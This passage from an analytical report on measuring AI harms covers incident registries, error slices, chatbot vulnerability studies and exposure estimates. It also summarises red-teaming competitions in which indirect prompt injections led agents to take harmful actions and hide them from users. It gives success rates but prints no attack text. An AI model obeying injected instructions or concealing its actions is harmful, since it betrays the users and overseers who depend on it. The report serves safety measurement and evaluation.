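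The registry is more useful for checking what a safety test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still run a destructive command or publish something unprompted. The registry's 92 failures without an attacker include both. A developer could compare its own tests with the registry in the same way and write new ones for the failures they miss.

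Some of the most useful fields are nearly empty. In 390 of the 487 cases, the sources didn't show whether a safeguard had held, and no source gave enough information to code the agent's access to tools. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records about generative systems in which the agent acted. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so there is no measure of independent agreement (kappa). The team's employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in making agents look insecure.

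### Weak spots in performance data

Databases contain only weaknesses that somebody has already noticed. To find new ones, a developer can divide test results into groups, called *slices*, and compare their error rates.

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 10,000 messages from people in distress, and 200 replies are dangerous. The error rate is 2%. The developer then separates the 500 messages that hint at suicide without naming it:

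| Slice | Messages | Dangerous replies | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints at suicide | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| All other messages | 9,500 | 140 | 1.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

The slice contains 5% of the messages and 30% of the dangerous replies. Its high rate of dangerous replies isn't visible in the overall rate because the slice is small. If such hints are more common in real use than in the test, the overall rate in real use will be higher than 2%. The developer can run the same comparison on deployment logs, but someone first has to judge a sample of the replies because the logs don't include correct answers.

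*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) gives a formal definition. A group is an error slice if

Error rate in the slice > Overall error rate + ε

where ε is a margin that the investigator chooses. The members should also be similar enough for a person to understand what they have in common. With a margin of five percentage points, the hints qualify, since 12% is more than 7%.

Software can search for slices that nobody thought of. Some methods group similar examples and look for groups with many errors. Others, such as SliceLine, try combinations of properties, for example "short, written at night and in Spanish". *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares several search methods by whether they recover slices the researchers already know. One score is how many of the ten examples that a method ranks as most typical of a slice belong to the known slice. A high score shows that a method can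 find weaknesses like those in the test, but a new product may have different ones.

A search can also select only the examples in a group that a model handles worst, then label them with the whole group's name. According to *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), models that do badly on these examples often do no worse than usual on the complete group. If the software reports a problem with "messages from teenagers" based on 40 messages, the developer should recalculate the error rate using all the messages from teenagers.

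### Slices that look bad by chance

Automatic searches check so many slices that some will look bad by chance. Twenty yes-or-no properties, for example, produce 760 combinations of two and 9,120 combinations of three.

Suppose the chatbot has the same 2% error rate on every kind of message, and the software checks 200 separate slices of 25 messages. A slice reaches 12% if it contains three dangerous replies. The chance of three or more is only 1.3% for any one slice, but across 200 slices the developer should expect two or three to reach 12% by chance, and the probability of at least one is 93%. People will probably think of a plausible explanation for each, such as that messages written at night are harder.

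To catch false finds, the developer can check each suspected slice on fresh data. In 500 new messages of the suspected kind, a slice with a true 12% rate of dangerous replies should produce about 60 of them, and a false find about 10.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, turned this into a procedure. They first fix the list of properties and split the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. In the discovery set, they compare the real slices with decoys, which are random groups of the same sizes, to see how large a gap chance alone can produce. They then test the slices that stand out on the holdout set, where the gap must be in the same direction and reach a minimum size, which they set at ten percentage points.

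One analysis tested 34 properties of questions about documents. In the discovery set, 20 properties showed a gap in error rate of at least ten points, but only one stood out clearly from the decoys. Questions with that property had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest. In the holdout set the gap shrank to five points, so the procedure rejected the property. The original gap was probably exaggerated because the property was selected for having a large one.

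The procedure can report weak spots that don't exist and miss ones that do. Repantis and colleagues tested it on shuffled errors, which had no real pattern. With either a standard correction for multiple tests or their own decoys, it still confirmed at least one weak spot in 1.4% to 8.5% of runs, and the decoys gave the higher rates. In their simulated audits of 115 to 160 examples with one real gap of ten points, the procedure confirmed the gap less than 4% of the time. The gap had to be at least 36 points for the procedure to confirm it in about 80% of simulations. If an audit of that size finds no weak spots, that is therefore only weak evidence that there are none.

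Confirming that a slice has a high error rate doesn't identify the cause. Repantis and colleagues confirmed five such slices in a test they designed, and all five involved questions that required several lookups in a row. A developer who listed each slice as a separate weakness would be overcounting.

### Attack competitions

Developers use *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave, because ordinary test messages seldom reveal what a determined attacker could do. An entry in a red-teaming dataset typically contains the attack, and ideally also the target model and whether the attack worked. Public datasets vary greatly in quality. Krawczyk and colleagues describe one with 602,000 unlabelled entries in several languages, which someone would have to judge before calculating a success rate.

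A much better documented dataset comes from a public competition on indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile instructions are in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the competition, co-wrote the paper.

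Removing duplicates left 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. By type of agent, the rates were 4.8% for tool use, 3.1% for operating a computer and 2.5% for coding.

The dataset is good evidence that the weakness is widespread. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that the problem comes from how developers train models to follow instructions rather than from one company's mistake.

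### What a success rate measures

The same competition can produce very different attack success rates, depending on whether the rate is a share of attempts, submissions or scenarios. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. Successes are 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) in the main rounds.

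Attack success rates also depend on the attackers' skill and effort. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. When the team reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.5% to 45%. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL replaced Gemini as the most vulnerable model, with a success rate of 53%, although neither model had changed between the two measurements.

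Persistence matters too. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a 0.5% chance of success, a hundred tries have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier contest with about 1.8 million attempts, also shows that repeating a selected set of attacks raises the success rate. One try per target produced violations for 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten tries the rate rose to nearly 100% for most models.

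Comparisons of attack success rates can mislead, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. One study had reported an 89% success rate for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. But the new method got 392 tries at each request and the older one got a single final try, so the figures couldn't show which was better. Errors in judging can also distort comparisons. In another of the paper's examples, two systems each fail half the time, and an automated judge is right about 80% of the replies from both. But the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more failures in one system and raises more false alarms in the other. A developer comparing two versions of a model should therefore keep the attacks, the number of tries and the scoring rules the same, and have people check the judge's accuracy on each version.

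An attack's measured success rate, even when carefully measured, is different from the probability of harm in use. Dziemian and colleagues gave attackers more information than they would usually have, including the full conversation and the exact action to aim for. They call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in deployment. Real attackers may know less, but they can also adapt over several turns.

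The probability of harm also depends on how often attackers try. Suppose 8.5% of attacks on one company's email agent succeed and the agent receives ten attacks a year, while only 0.5% succeed against another company's agent, which receives 10,000. The first company can expect about one successful attack a year and the second about 50, even though the second has the more robust agent. The amount of damage depends on what each agent has permission to do.

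## Finding which people and organisations are most easily harmed

To find who is most susceptible to harm, investigators have to compare what happened to different people or organisations that used the same system in the same way. Testers can attack software to find its technical weaknesses, but they cannot ethically send dangerous replies to people in distress to see who gets hurt. A list of victims is not enough, because some groups may use the system more than others. If 30 of a chatbot's 40 recorded victims are teenagers, teenagers may be easier to harm, or they may use it more.

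Suppose 1,000 teenagers and 1,000 adults receive the same dangerous reply, and 20 of the teenagers and five of the adults then injure themselves. Because both groups were equally exposed to the same hazard, this would be good evidence that the teenagers were more susceptible. Real comparisons are rarely this simple, partly because a chatbot may respond differently to different people. In an exploratory comparison, *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 asked fewer probing questions when users reported more depression, anxiety and loneliness. If those users come to more harm, the chatbot's replies may be part of the reason.

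Simulated users can help to isolate the chatbot's contribution to harm. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes SIM-VAIL, an audit that keeps the system the same while varying the user. It uses scripted users, such as a depressed person who plays down suicidal thoughts, and control users. But a simulated user can't be harmed, so the audit can't show who would suffer most from a given reply.

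### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of susceptibility in real conversations. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The study used a random sample of about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model removed those with little relevance, such as routine coding, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from the ratings and from summaries of clustered conversations instead of reading the chats.

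Three of the scales measure "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A conversation in which Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot has severe potential for distorted beliefs, whether or not the user is convinced. *Actual* disempowerment requires a sign in the conversation that the distortion took place, such as the user stating a new false belief or regretting having sent a message that Claude drafted.

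The other four scales measure "amplifying factors", which the team expected to make disempowerment more likely. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rate of severe cases for each:

| Factor | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or has almost no human contact | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of self depends on the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
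| Reliance and dependency | The user can't get through the day without it | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to it as a master or a god | 1 in 3,900 |

About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. The model detected signs of actually distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actually distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of actually distorted value judgements.

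As each factor became more severe, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential mostly rose, most steadily for vulnerability and reliance. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, Sharma and colleagues found that the share showing signs of actual harm also rose with every factor, most strongly with authority projection and attachment. This second result is more relevant to susceptibility because it concerns how often harm follows once the hazard is present.

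### How reliable the ratings are

To check the ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 cases and came within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks because, on a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". With only one human rater, the check also can't show whether two people would agree.

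The 50 conversations included extra cases that an earlier version of the software had rated severe, because a random 50 would probably have contained no severe cases. As a result, the check can't be used to estimate how often the model raises false alarms in ordinary use. Rates are so low that if the process wrongly found severe belief distortion in just 1 in 2,000 conversations, errors would account for about two thirds of the reported cases. The screening step also caused some cases to be missed. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, it removed 12% of those that the full ratings would have marked moderate or severe on any scale.

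The ratings of actual harm have the weakest support. The team adjusted the instructions until the results matched its own judgement on a handful of examples. The team argues that a model prone to false alarms would have produced many during the search for those examples. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how many real cases the model missed.

### One transcript for both cause and harm

The same model rated both the factor and the harm from the same transcript, and under its rules one remark can raise both ratings. The vulnerability rules count suicidal thoughts as severe. Under the rules for distorted beliefs, a mental health crisis raises the stakes, and when the stakes are high, a single unfounded confirmation can be enough for a "moderate" rating. Suppose two users ask whether a friend secretly hates them, and Claude tells both that the friend definitely does. If only one user mentions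 suicidal thoughts, that conversation may score higher on both scales despite the identical replies.

Other features of a conversation can produce the same pattern. A chat of 200 messages gives the user more chances to reveal distress, and Claude more chances to say something harmful, than a chat of four. People who are attached to Claude may also be more likely to come back and describe what happened, which would make actual harm easier to detect among them.

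Differences in conversation topic can also distort comparisons between groups of users. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Suppose the rate is 8% for relationships and 0.5% for everything else, for all users. If relationships make up 80% of vulnerable users' conversations but only 5% of other users', the overall rates are 6.5% and about 0.9%. Vulnerable users would then appear to be at seven times the risk, even though vulnerability has no effect on the rate within either topic.

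An apparent vulnerability may also be a result of the harm. A chatbot that agrees that a user's colleagues are spying on them could cause the distress that the model then rates as vulnerability. Psychiatrists have a similar difficulty with "AI-associated psychosis", a label for cases in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened while someone was using a chatbot. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, reports of these cases can suggest how chatbots might cause or worsen psychotic symptoms, but can't establish that they do.

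A single conversation also doesn't show the user's history. Somebody who sounds calm in it may have talked to Claude every night for six months, and somebody who lost a friend over a message Claude wrote may never mention it. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their rates of actual harm are probably too low. Severe vulnerability in 1 in 300 conversations doesn't mean that 1 in 300 users are severely vulnerable, because one person in crisis might account for 40 conversations.

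The study therefore shows which conversations deserve attention, but not that any of the four factors causes harm. A better version could have one rater read only the user's opening messages and another read only the chatbot's replies, then compare conversations of similar length on the same topic. A case-control study, which compares people who were harmed with similar people who were not, could provide stronger evidence on whether these factors contribute to harm.

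### Why approval ratings are a poor sign of harm

People harmed by an AI system may not give it a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated, about 80% of which had a thumbs up. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions all had a higher share of thumbs up than the average.

Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted values that weren't their own. This doesn't show that ratings reliably reveal harm, because such cases count under the rules only if the user expresses regret or discomfort, and unhappy users are likely to give low ratings. The rules for distorted beliefs don't require regret, and there approval stayed above average even when the user had adopted the false belief, since someone who thinks Claude has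 helped uncover a conspiracy has reason to be grateful.

A company that looks for harm only in conversations that users rated thumbs-down will miss people who don't know they have been misled. OpenAI's method of looking for conversations in which users grow upset misses the same people. Approval ratings also come only from people who choose to give them. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it can't show which reply the user liked.

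Over about a year, the share of rated conversations that showed signs of vulnerability rose substantially. Users may have been in more trouble, or different people may have started giving ratings. Transcripts show only the vulnerability that users reveal, so the share could also have risen because users became more willing to talk about their troubles.

### Surveys and trials

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people about themselves first and measuring the outcome later. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Although most of them used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not for company, loneliness fell about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect. The benefit was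 greater for people who had held their accounts longer, but daily time spent with AI made no detectable difference.

Participants were randomly assigned to give up AI for two weeks, so the break itself probably caused the average improvement. Account age was not randomly assigned, and people who joined ChatGPT early may differ from later users in their age, work or social life, any of which could explain why they benefited more. An old account may also reflect more accumulated exposure rather than greater susceptibility. Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who felt unable to cope without it probably did not take part.

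Other trials have measured attitudes. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who initially trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, became more dependent on it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people in which daily chats with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But participants who wanted social connection saw the companion as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their interactions with people. An average effect of zero can therefore hide differences between users. However, researchers who check enough subgroups will find some differences by chance, as will software that searches test results for weak spots.

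Longer studies can follow people's habits, but they lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached only 439 of them about a year later. If the people who fared worst were the least likely to answer, the survey will underestimate the harm. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who did not reply.

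### Susceptible organisations

An organisation is susceptible if its staffing, rules or habits make a system's errors more likely to hurt someone. Suppose two hospitals use the same software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it misses 100 cases a year in each. Nurses at one hospital notice 90 of these in time. The other has half as many nurses at night, and they notice 60, so four times as many patients come to harm there. An investigator would need the hospitals' patient records to discover this difference, because the software's log contains no warning for a case it missed.

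In the British visa case that Hoffmann describes, the government was probably susceptible because it relied on the testing company's checks and did not question an implausible verdict. Because this explanation comes from a single case, an investigator would have to test it by finding other organisations that received similarly implausible verdicts and seeing whether those that questioned them harmed fewer people.

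### Comparing the data with expert ratings

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is much broader than any of these datasets. For each of the 24 risks, experts rated the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy from 1 to 5. AI users, and people affected by AI without necessarily using it, had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Companies that provide computing power or data mostly scored 2. Among sectors, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. Health care scored 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination, and overreliance and unsafe use, while hotels, restaurants and farming scored lower.

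The experts agreed mainly on the extreme ratings. They reached consensus on 81% of the actor ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Data would be most useful for these middle ratings.

The best data concern AI users and the risk of overreliance. Chat logs and trials can't confirm that users as a whole should be rated 4 or 5, but they can show how much users differ, which a single rating hides. There is much less evidence about people who never use the system themselves, such as job applicants it rejects, who leave no chat logs.

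To compare sectors, investigators could count the incidents in each one, but they would also need to know how much each sector uses AI and how many of its incidents become public. The Claude study can't fill this gap because it compares conversation topics rather than sectors. Potential for disempowerment was several times more common in conversations about health than in those about business and finance, but investigators can't learn how well a hospital copes with faulty software from someone at home asking Claude about a headache.

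Some ratings may be impossible to test with incident data. For instance, the experts agreed that AI users are extremely vulnerable to the concentration of power in a few hands. This change in society happens slowly, with no obvious event to count, so expert judgement will probably remain the main evidence.

### The costs of calling people vulnerable

Software that identifies vulnerable people has to search their most private conversations for signs of abuse, illness or suicidal thoughts. Privacy rules can keep researchers from seeing those conversations, but the rules also make mistakes harder to find. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude. The groups wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. A badly worded question could put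 conversations in the wrong category, and nobody could read the conversations to check. The groups had tested their questions on public chat logs, but some that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

Even a fairly accurate model would wrongly flag many conversations. Suppose it detects 90% of conversations that involve a severe crisis and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 1 in 300 conversations involves such a crisis, 77% of the flags will be wrong. A published statistic based on these flags would make severe vulnerability look about four times as common as it is. If the company attached the flags to accounts, it would also treat many people as fragile without good reason, perhaps by restricting what they could discuss. Users who noticed might stop mentioning their problems, and the company would then learn less from its logs about those who needed help.

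Labels for whole groups can also lead to circular reasoning. *Who's in Charge?* typically raises a user's vulnerability rating by one level if the user is under 18, so a teenager with ordinary worries is rated mildly vulnerable when an adult with the same worries would not be. That may be a reasonable precaution, but the ratings can't then be used to show that teenagers are more vulnerable, because the rule itself raises their ratings.

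Labelling the situation is usually safer than labelling the person. A developer learns more from "recently bereaved and talking to nobody else" than from "vulnerable user", and the description stops being true when the person's life improves. Researchers can study such situations across many conversations without attaching a label to anyone's account. A company that wants to intervene during a crisis has to flag the conversation, but it can delete the flag afterwards. It should also test whether the intervention helps. Sharma and colleagues describe one group of conversations in which people in acute suicidal crises refused to contact a helpline, and many became angry when Claude suggested it.

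## Measuring exposure

A rising number of incident records doesn't show that an AI system has become more dangerous. As Abraham, Chen and colleagues explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), a raw count mixes harm per use with the amount of use and the reporting rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for the incident rate shows this:

Records = Harm per use × Amount of use × Reporting rate

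Suppose people in distress have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in one year. Two in a million lead to an injury, and 10% of the injuries reach a database, which makes 200 injuries and 20 records. The next year the developer improves the safeguards, and only one conversation in a million leads to an injury. But the number of conversations doubles, and after a famous lawsuit 20% of injuries reach the database. There are still 200 injuries but now 40 records, so the number of records has doubled even though the risk per conversation has halved.

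The database would also hold 40 records if the number of conversations had quadrupled and the reporting rate had stayed at 10%. In that case 400 people would have been hurt, twice as many as the year before. Both situations produce the same number of records, but an investigator who also knows the number of conversations can tell them apart.

### Choosing a denominator

The best unit of exposure is usually the occasion on which the harm could happen. Every unit treats some unequal things as equal, however:

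| System | Unit | What the unit hides |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Mile | A mile of empty motorway is easier than a mile of city centre |
| Software that screens job applicants | Decision | The same software may reject one person at 50 employers |
| Chatbot | User | One person says hello, and another writes every night |
| Chatbot | Conversation | One has four messages, and another has 400 |
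| Agent | Tool call | Long tasks count for more than short ones |

Measuring exposure in conversations instead of users can reverse a conclusion about whether harm is rising. Suppose a chatbot has a million users in each of two years. In the first year, they have 10 conversations each and 100 people come to harm. In the second, they have 40 each and 200 come to harm. Harm per user has doubled, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, while harm per conversation has halved, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. Both rates are correct, but a parent deciding whether to let a child open an account needs the rate per user, and a developer checking whether a new safeguard works needs the rate per conversation.

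The difference can be even larger with agents. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 tool calls per task, an email agent makes two, and each does damage in one task out of 100. Measured per call, the email agent looks 100 times as dangerous.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports signs of suicide risk by user and by message. Around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Around 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Because the two figures also use different definitions, an analyst can't combine them to find how many such messages each person sends. A single message may also be too small a unit because, as OpenAI later noted, signs of danger can be spread over several messages that look ordinary on their own.

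Exposure can also be measured by time spent using a system. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Among a million teenagers, 2% would be 20,000 people, and if safeguards weaken in long conversations, that small group matters much more than the average.

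Some denominators are easy to find but hardly change, so they are nearly useless for studying trends. Mengesha and colleagues considered investment scams that use deepfakes. One possible denominator is the number of American adults who use the internet, which has been stable at about 249 million since 2023. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, so complaints per adult online rose by about half. But if scammers made three times as many attempts, each attempt became half as likely to produce a complaint. Attempts would be a better denominator, but nobody has a reliable count of them.

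### Four tiers of evidence

Mengesha and colleagues sort estimates of exposure and harm into four tiers by the strength of the evidence: direct measurement, combined proxies, expert estimates and abstention. They give the final answer the same confidence as the weaker of the two estimates.

Crash filings are an example of direct measurement. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars, and the filings contain 537 relevant crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Even these filings need careful handling, because two companies may report the same crash.

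The team had to estimate miles driven by combining two proxies: running totals from an industry association and mileage milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator. This gave about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5.

One step in that calculation is doubtful. The team estimated the industry's total miles from Waymo's by averaging two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The 49% is a share of miles, but the 68% is a share of crash reports. Using the 68% for miles assumes that all companies' cars crash equally often per mile, which is what the crash rate is meant to measure. This makes little difference to the conclusion, because using either share alone would give a 2025 rate of roughly 7.5 or 4.4 crashes per million miles, both below the 2024 rate.

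When no combination of sources gives even a rough number, the next option is to ask experts for an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues found no such combination for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases in 2024. Federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches over several years, but nobody adds up the searches by state and local police, who do most of them. The researchers recommended asking experts but did not do so. If a panel of detectives and defence lawyers put the number of wrongful arrests between 20 and 500 a year, the estimate would be rough but usable, even though the top of the range is 25 times the bottom.

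If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the investigator should abstain. The team also abstained on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial companies, where the data conflicted. In a yearly collection of breaches compiled by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the records didn't give the organisation's size, and the contributors to the collection change from year to year. Failed attacks mostly go unreported, so the team also had no usable total of attempted attacks as a denominator. A regulator can still use such an abstention to see which data to demand.

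### Surveys, web traffic and other proxies

A proxy can miss many users and still show a trend correctly, provided it misses the same share each year. If the number of users doubles from 100 million to 200 million, a proxy that always captures 60% of them will show a rise from 60 million to 120 million, which is also a doubling. If the proxy's coverage instead falls from 80% to 60%, it will show a rise from 80 million to 120 million, and use will appear to have grown by only 50%.

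**Surveys** can cover people whatever product they use and include questions about purpose. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of American teenagers said they had got emotional support from chatbots. Logs seem to show much less of this. In a study of ChatGPT conversations, 1.9% were about relationships, feelings and personal reflection, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. The two figures are compatible because the survey counts people and the log study counts conversations. Someone who confides in a chatbot in two of 100 conversations counts as one person in a survey, but only 2% of their logged conversations would show it. The log study also left out users under 18, according to Gizmodo, so it can't be used to check a survey of teenagers.

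Surveys of people at particular risk give more detail, but about a group that isn't typical. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people about chatbots and emotional support, 94.6% of whom had received a mental health diagnosis at some time. It counts participants as exposed to harmful behaviour if they report that a chatbot encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Users who still hold the belief are unlikely to report the last of these. The proportion of participants counted as having suicidal thoughts also depends on the definition, since 37.1% had had active suicidal thoughts in the past year, but 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts of some kind, including a passive wish to be dead.

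**Web traffic** data allow monthly comparisons between rival products, which few other public sources offer. But visits to a chatbot's website don't capture use through its phone app or through other products, such as Gemini in Google's search engine. If users move from websites to apps, web traffic will understate the growth in use.

The number of downloads is a possible proxy for exposure to models that anyone can run on their own computers. A company may download a model once and use it to serve a million customers, while an automatic testing system may download the same file every hour without serving any users. Download counts are therefore better for showing that a model is available than for estimating how many people come into contact with it.

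**GitHub stars** are a weaker proxy. GitHub is a site where programmers share code, and a star is roughly a bookmark. Abraham and colleagues used the stars of eight popular repositories to estimate the spread of deepfake software. They gave the stars a half-life of 24 months, so 10,000 stars from two years ago count as 5,000. This sensibly allows for abandoned software, but the half-life is an assumption. People can also star a program they never run, or use one without starring it, and developers can inflate the count with fake accounts. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that exposure proxies are imperfect.

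**Internet scans** look for AI servers that answer requests from anyone online. They are useful for studying attacks, because an attacker must be able to reach a server to break into it. They measure ordinary use poorly. A scan counts a forgotten test machine and a busy hospital server as one each, misses everything behind a firewall, and may include decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers.

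Developers can measure use directly, but they choose what to publish. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers only individual plans, so it leaves out use through employers. The advocacy group Common Sense Media pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many parents and teenagers had linked their accounts, or how often its safety alerts fail to go out. Without those figures, a parent can't tell whether the alerts protect most teenagers or very few.

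### Estimating harmful replies about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues combined several of these proxies to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to suicidal users. Their question, in the four-part form described earlier, covers US conversations in which a user seeks help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They compared 2024 with 2025 in four steps.

1. **Users.** They took published numbers of weekly ChatGPT users worldwide, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed that 18% were in the United States, then scaled up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly users at the start and 243 million at the end.
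2. **Exposure.** They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, as OpenAI had estimated for ChatGPT. Over the year, that made about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Harm.** From OpenAI's test results, they assumed that replies were undesired in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That made about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.
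4. **Rate.** Dividing harm by exposure gives 60% for 2024 and 33% for 2025.

Exposure tripled and total harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, so harm per conversation fell to a little over half its earlier level. The paper prints this ratio as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but it should be 1.7/3, which is about 0.57, or 0.56 from the unrounded figures. The team calls this pattern "mitigating", meaning that each conversation is less dangerous but total harm is still rising because more people are exposed.

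The yearly totals conceal what happened within 2025. If the number of users grew steadily over the year, the team's assumptions imply roughly the following:

| Period | Relevant conversations | Assumed undesired share | Harmful conversations per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 200,000 |
| January–July 2025 | 5.5 million | 60% | 470,000 |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 250,000 |
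| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 120,000 |

By the end of 2025, the estimated monthly harm was well below the 2024 average, although the total for 2025 was higher than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period. A regulator who read only the yearly result might conclude that harm was still growing.

The estimate of 243 million weekly users is nearly as high as the number of American adults online, and it probably counts many people two or three times, because someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is a user of each. The 0.15% figure counts users rather than conversations, so a person who writes about suicide on five nights in a week counts once. It also covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the question includes anyone looking for help with suicidal thoughts. Both make the estimate of exposure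 too low, though false alarms, which OpenAI acknowledges, could make it too high.

OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and the team applied it to all 24 months, although people's use of ChatGPT was changing. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice had become the largest category of requests. If only 0.10% of users had relevant conversations in 2024, exposure that year would have been about 2.7 million instead of 4 million. The estimated rate would still have been 60%. The team calculated harm by multiplying exposure by an assumed share, then divided harm by exposure to get the rate, so any error in exposure cancels out.

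The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's test scores. User numbers affect it only by giving more weight to the busier months. OpenAI chose test examples that were likely to produce bad replies, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It also counted a reply as undesired if it didn't fully comply with OpenAI's rules, even if it didn't encourage suicide. The figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably much too high for both reasons.

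The direction of the change is more credible. If the tests exaggerated every model's failures tenfold, the rate would still have fallen by the same proportion, from 6% to 3.3%. OpenAI also estimated a 65% fall in undesired replies about self-harm as it introduced the new model and other safeguards. On its set of more than 1,000 hard conversations, undesired replies fell 61%, from 23% to 9%, between the August and October versions of GPT-5. Two other self-harm tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) show smaller drops of 47% and 44% between the same versions. All of these figures come from OpenAI itself, and clinicians who rated the model's replies on mental health topics agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

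### How certain the result is

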